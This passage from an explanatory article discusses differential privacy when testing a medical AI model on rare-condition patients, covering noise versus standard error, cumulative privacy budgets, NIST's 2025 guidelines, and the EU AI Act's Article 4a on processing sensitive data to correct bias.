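| 200 | 0.7 points | 7 points |
| 2,000 | 0.07 points | 0.7 points |

If the hospital reserves a fifth of its patients for testing, about 200 of them will have the condition. Even without privacy noise, an accuracy near 80% measured on 200 people has a standard error of about 3 points. Publishing that accuracy at ε = 1 adds little uncertainty, but at ε = 0.1 the noise is larger than the standard error. Reserving these patients also leaves only 800 with the condition for training, which raises the privacy term for the last layer from 0.023 to 0.028.

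Training and testing on different patients keeps the two privacy budgets separate, because each patient's record enters only one of the computations. Repeated tests on the same patients add up. Twelve monthly reports at ε = 0.1 use a total ε of 1.2 by simple addition, and the total is three times as high for a patient who belongs to three of the published groups.

Keeping the results inside the hospital reduces the exposure but doesn't remove it. If developers use the test results to choose the final model, that choice can leak information about the test patients, as tuning can, so the choice needs its own privacy budget.

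The alternative is to ask some patients for permission to use their records for testing without DP, so that the hospital can publish exact figures for them. But for a rare condition, few people may agree, and those who do may differ from those who don't. The consent also has to cover the kind of inference described above, which patients are unlikely to expect from a percentage in a report.

### What official guidance says

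NIST published the final version of *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025) in March 2025. In NIST's announcement, co-author Gary Howarth says that small groups tend to stand out more, so protecting them may take more noise. NIST's slides on the 2023 draft list systemic bias as a hazard of differential privacy, because noise affects small groups more and can create or amplify bias.

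Whether a small group needs more noise depends on the statistic. For a count, DP requires the same noise whatever the group's size. At ε = 0.1, the noise has a standard deviation of about 14, which hardly matters in a count of 10,000 but makes a count of 20 almost useless. For an average, such as accuracy, a small group needs more noise, as in the table above. Howarth adds that there is no simple rule for balancing privacy with usefulness, so developers have to decide each time they apply DP.

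To check whether a model works for a minority, a developer may need data on ethnicity or health, which EU law specially protects. Article 4a of the EU's AI Act now addresses this. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, added the article and entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*.

As Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains, Article 4a allows providers of high-risk AI systems to process such data in exceptional cases, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The conditions include the following:

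- Other data, such as synthetic or anonymized data, would not be enough.
- Technical limits restrict further use of the data, and security is state of the art.
- The provider deletes the data once it has corrected the bias.

The article gives providers and deployers of other AI systems and models the same option. National Law Review reports that, while the amendment was still a proposal, the EU's data protection bodies recommended keeping the strict-necessity test and clearly limiting the scope. EU data protection law otherwise still applies, according to the amended text published by Osborne Clarke (2026).

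The conditions that Cuatrecasas lists don't set a value for ε, but the one about synthetic data could still matter for private training. Private synthetic data lose information about rare cases, so they may fail to reveal the bias a developer is looking for. Documenting that failure would presumably help to show that the real data are necessary.

Deletion may cause more difficulty because methods that set a clipping bound for each group need the group labels throughout training, and a later version of the model may need them again. Deleting the records also doesn't remove what the model has already learned from them, so a model trained without DP may still reveal who was in the group.
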